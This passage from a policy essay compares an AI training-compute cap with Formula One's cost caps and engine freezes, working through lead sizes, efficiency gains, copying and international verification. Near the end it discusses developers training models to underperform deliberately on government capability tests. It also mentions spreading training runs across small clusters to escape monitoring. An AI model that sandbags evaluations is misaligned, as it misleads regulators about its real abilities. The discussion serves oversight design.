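| Both can train at the cap | 1 | 1.44 | 1.4 |
| The cap is three times the rival's largest run | 3 | 1.44 | 4.3 |
| The cap is no lower than the leader's largest run | 10 | 1.44 | 14.4 |
| Both can train at the cap, and the rival copies within two months | 1 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
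| Both can train at the cap, but the rival can't copy and its methods improve only twofold a year (after three years) | 1 | 4.87 | 4.9 |

A cap that both the leader and the rival can reach removes most of the leader's advantage at once, but the remaining 1.4 doesn't shrink while the lag stays at four months. The rival gets much closer but stays behind unless it finds better methods of its own.

If the rival can't reach the cap, the result depends on how far short it falls. If it can't copy, the gap begins at 1.4 and widens every year. The rival in the last row is closer after three years than it would be without a cap, but it is still falling further behind.

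The cap also shortens the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level. If both developers kept increasing their training compute 4.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 13.5-fold a year, and the rival would need just over a year. Under a cap that both can reach, the rival would need four months.

These figures probably overstate the gap between the best American and Chinese developers. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the whole American lead at about four to eight months. At the growth rates above, that lead amounts to about 2.4 to 5.7 times as much effective compute, well below 14.4 times.

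The cap's effect also depends on how fast methods improve, because the same delay in copying leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead of threefold, a four-month delay would put the follower behind by a factor of 2.2.

### How long the leader's advantages last

A racing team's car design loses much of its value when the rules are reset, but its wind tunnel and experienced departments remain useful for many years. An AI leader under a cap would keep its methods, data, staff and the models it had already trained.

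Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much developers differ in what they get from their compute. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation was:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

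The period term covers progress that all developers share. The developer term covers a company's own methods and data, and the model term covers anything specific to one model. A developer term of d has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(d ÷ 0.79). DeepSeek's term of 0.28 makes it 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer. OpenAI's term of 0.81 makes it about ten times as efficient as a typical small developer, or between four and five times as efficient as DeepSeek.

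If the leader in the example had an advantage that large in its methods, a cap that both could reach would leave it four to five times ahead instead of 1.4 times. But the margin of error on OpenAI's term includes zero, and the compute figures for its large models come from outside estimates.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. This suggests a cap would remove the largest source of the leaders' advantage over developers with less compute. But their data exclude reasoning models, so the result may not hold for today's best systems.

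They also found large differences between models from the same developer. After they allowed for compute, developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this range may come from models built for special purposes, but the range still suggests that a developer with good methods can produce a disappointing model, as Mercedes produced a disappointing car in 2022.

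A leader could also keep using a model it trained before the cap. New technical rules force a racing team to replace its car, but a training cap would leave an existing model as capable as before. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that deletion would be hard to verify because anyone with access can copy the files.

Suppose the leader's best model took 10 units of compute to train and the cap is 3. If better methods cut the compute needed to train an equally good model by a factor of three each year, the leader will need about 13 months to match its old model under the cap. A rival that can train at the cap but is four months behind in methods will need about 17 months. The old model would therefore keep the leader ahead for much longer than four months, and the leader could use it for research during that time.

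The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would reduce this research advantage. Companies could use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would delay the benefit of a new model, but a leader could still use an old model that was better than anything its rivals had.

### Falling compute needs and a fixed cap

Diminishing returns narrow the gap between competitors only if they are approaching a limit on performance. Physics and the technical rules limit how fast a Formula One car can go. A training cap would limit the number of operations, but nobody knows how much capability developers could eventually get from that number.

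AI developers don't appear to be close to the limit of efficiency gains. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50. Efficiency also varies widely within single companies, which suggests that many models could still improve. If developers can keep finding large gains for years, the gaps between them may not shrink as they do in racing under stable rules until much later.

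The same progress makes a fixed cap less effective at limiting what AI can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned of this in 2024 and added that cheaper hardware would have a similar effect. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies these rates to a capability that now requires 100 times the compute that the cap allows.

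| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the capability is possible under the cap | Cap after two years that keeps the compute needed at 100 times the cap, as a share of the original cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1/9 |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 1/100 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1/3,600 |

A government that wanted to keep a capability out of reach would have to lower the cap repeatedly or restrict research into better methods. These two measures would affect the leader's position differently.

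Lowering the cap would allow more developers to reach it. Suppose the cap starts at the size of the leader's present run, which is ten times the rival's, and falls by two-thirds each year. If the rival's largest run stays the same size, the leader's advantage falls from 14.4 to 4.8 after one year and 1.6 after two. By then the cap has removed nearly all of the difference in training compute.

Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. If these restrictions stopped new discoveries but not the spread of existing methods, a rival with a four-month lag could catch up completely in four months. If they stopped both, the leader would keep its 1.4 advantage, as a manufacturer keeps a lead in power during a strict engine freeze. Enforcing the restrictions would mean checking what researchers know and do. Barnett suggests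 regular interviews, which researchers could avoid by moving to a country that refused to take part.

### What rivals can see and copy

Formula One teams can photograph a rival's car at every race and hire the people who designed it. They can see the shape of a new part but still have to work out why it makes the car faster and whether it would suit their own. AI developers can keep their designs out of sight, though anyone who uses a model can study its answers.

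Secrecy has not always delayed copying for long. OpenAI published no detailed account of how it trained o1, but DeepSeek soon built a comparable model. Lawfare argues that the method was probably quite simple and consisted of rewarding an existing language model for correct answers to hard problems. Once other developers knew that such a model was possible, they had a good idea of what to try.

The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American ones. The project estimates that they are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of their progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. On these figures, Chinese developers working alone would advance at one-third to two-thirds of their present pace.

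In the example, the rival's methods improve twofold a year and the leader's improve threefold, which puts the rival at 63% of the leader's pace on a logarithmic scale. That is near the top of the same range, so the gap could widen faster than the table shows if copying stopped.

A cap would give the leading AI developer more reason to keep rivals from learning its methods. Without a cap, a rival that learns them still has less compute. Under a cap, the methods may be the leader's main remaining advantage, so publishing a paper or losing a senior researcher would do more harm to its lead. A racing team has to race its best car to win, but an AI developer can keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one. Developers that need the income from their best model may not be able to do this for long.

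### Resets, and what happens when a cap ends

Formula One's constructors' title has often changed hands in the first season of a rules reset, as it did in 2009, 2014 and 2022. The FIA announces resets in advance, and every team has to design for the new rules. New approaches to AI follow no such schedule, and the developer that discovers one gets a head start. So far, that has often been one of the richer developers.

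A cap could still make a discovery by a poorer developer more valuable. Suppose the rival finds a method that makes training twice as efficient, and the leader has not yet copied it. Without a cap, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of 14.4 to 7.2. Under a cap that both can reach, the rival moves ahead by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.44, or about 1.4. The rival loses that lead once the leader copies the method, but the cap prevents the leader from using the method in a much larger training run.

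A low cap might also prevent such discoveries. felipecalerof argues that reasoning methods would not have worked in a model as small as GPT-2, however much research compute a developer had. If the next important method needs models larger than the cap allows, developers may never find out that it works. The ranking of developers would then change less than the ranking of teams has after Formula One's resets.

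A leader that kept buying chips during a cap could regain its tenfold compute advantage when the cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two possibilities for a developer that has temporarily stopped scaling up its training runs. It might quickly return to the level it would otherwise have reached, or it might resume at its old pace and never recover the lost time. The actual outcome would probably be somewhere in between.

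Racing offers little evidence about what happens after a cap ends. Both engine freezes ended when the FIA introduced completely new engines, so no manufacturer could resume developing the old ones. The end of the token system in 2017 is a better parallel, because the hybrid engines remained in use. Rivals first used the new freedom to catch up, and Mercedes then used it to pull away.

### Whether one regulator could check everyone

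Under the FIA's financial regulations, Formula One teams must accept the spending rules to enter the championship. The FIA checks every team's accounts. For 2024, it found that all teams and engine makers had stayed within the cap and that Aston Martin had committed only a procedural breach, according to Autosport's *All to know about the F1 cost cap*. Teams also readily report one another, which makes the FIA's work easier, as Chatham House notes.

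A government could have authority similar to the FIA's over the developers in its own country. The AI Futures Project thinks American regulators could place auditors inside AI companies, with the same access as trusted employees. With only a few large companies to audit, the regulators would be in a position fairly close to the FIA's.

The comparison fails across borders. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that America can't pause because China won't. A cap on American developers alone would be like a cost cap that half the teams could ignore, which Formula One has never had. The voluntary spending agreement of 2009 came closest, but it collapsed once Ferrari and Red Bull left the teams' association.

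An international cap would need inspectors whom rival states trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this might work. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips and exclude sites too small for a large training run. The remaining data centres would record what their chips did. Inspectors could rerun some of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trusted, then check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

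They could also limit how much data passes between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have enough outside bandwidth to answer customers' questions but not to take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart still think this would be difficult, and most of the methods they describe need years of development. Physical inspection could replace some of the missing technology if governments allowed it.

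Barnett notes that most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which would help inspectors. Better methods for training across many sites would make their task harder, because a developer could spread a forbidden run over clusters each small enough to escape monitoring.

Competitors would also have to agree to the cap. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that a Chinese developer slightly behind might accept a slowdown that preserved a small American lead, because it could lose an unrestricted race by much more. It compares this position to that of the Soviets when nuclear arms talks began. In the worked example, a common cap reduces the leader's advantage by nine-tenths, so the leader has good reason to refuse a cap that its rival has good reason to sign. Red Bull likewise supported the 2022 engine freeze because it feared falling behind without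 one.

### Adjusting limits by measured capability

The AI Futures Project's main alternatives to a pause would limit how companies use their compute or which models they use for research. Under one version, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. It would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. The government would measure progress, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the percentages.

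Limiting each company to a percentage of its compute would slow every company but would not equalise them. If the leader has ten times as much compute as its rival, 5% of its compute is still ten times 5% of the rival's. *Examining Formula One's cost cap* (Leigh, 2023) contrasts the sport's fixed cap with European football's Financial Fair Play rules. The football rules tied clubs' spending to their income, which let rich clubs continue to outspend poor ones. Percentage limits on compute would favour leaders in the same way, although the published safety research might help rivals learn the leaders' methods.

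Adjusting the limits by measured capability could also give companies a reason to underperform deliberately, as ADUO gave engine makers in 2026. An AI company could train its model to do badly on tests so that the government wouldn't tighten the limits. The AI Futures Project recognises this risk.

ADUO rewards only the manufacturer that appears weak, while the proposed percentages would apply equally to all leading AI companies. If the government based the percentages on the best model's score, a company in third place would gain nothing by hiding its ability. The leader could gain by hiding its own, but the looser limits would also help its rivals. If each company's limit instead depended on its own score, all of them would have a reason to underperform, as engine makers do under ADUO.

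An AI company would lose much less than a racing team by deliberately underperforming. The FIA measures engines during races, so a manufacturer that holds back power gives up speed when points are at stake. An AI model could fail a government test and still work normally for its developer afterward. The AI Futures Project suggests giving the model extra training on the tested tasks to reveal hidden ability, and using automated auditors to look for signs that the company trained it to underperform.

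These checks would not help if the test measured the wrong thing. The FIA's index leaves out the electrical side of the power unit, and an AI index could likewise miss gains in abilities its benchmarks don't cover. The AI Futures Project would focus the measure on risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and keep some of the tests private. That would make the score more relevant, but it would give companies more reason to dispute which abilities count, as engine makers did when they helped design the FIA's index.

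*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also proposes limits, modelled on the Basel III rules for banks, that would tighten when AI capabilities were improving quickly and relax when progress slowed. The thresholds would move partly because companies could game fixed ones, but a company that can't predict the threshold can still try to influence the measurement of progress. The paper also acknowledges that its index can't by itself distinguish a general acceleration from competitive racing or the spread of ideas between companies. A regulator could therefore tighten the limits because weaker developers were catching up, even if the leader had hardly advanced.
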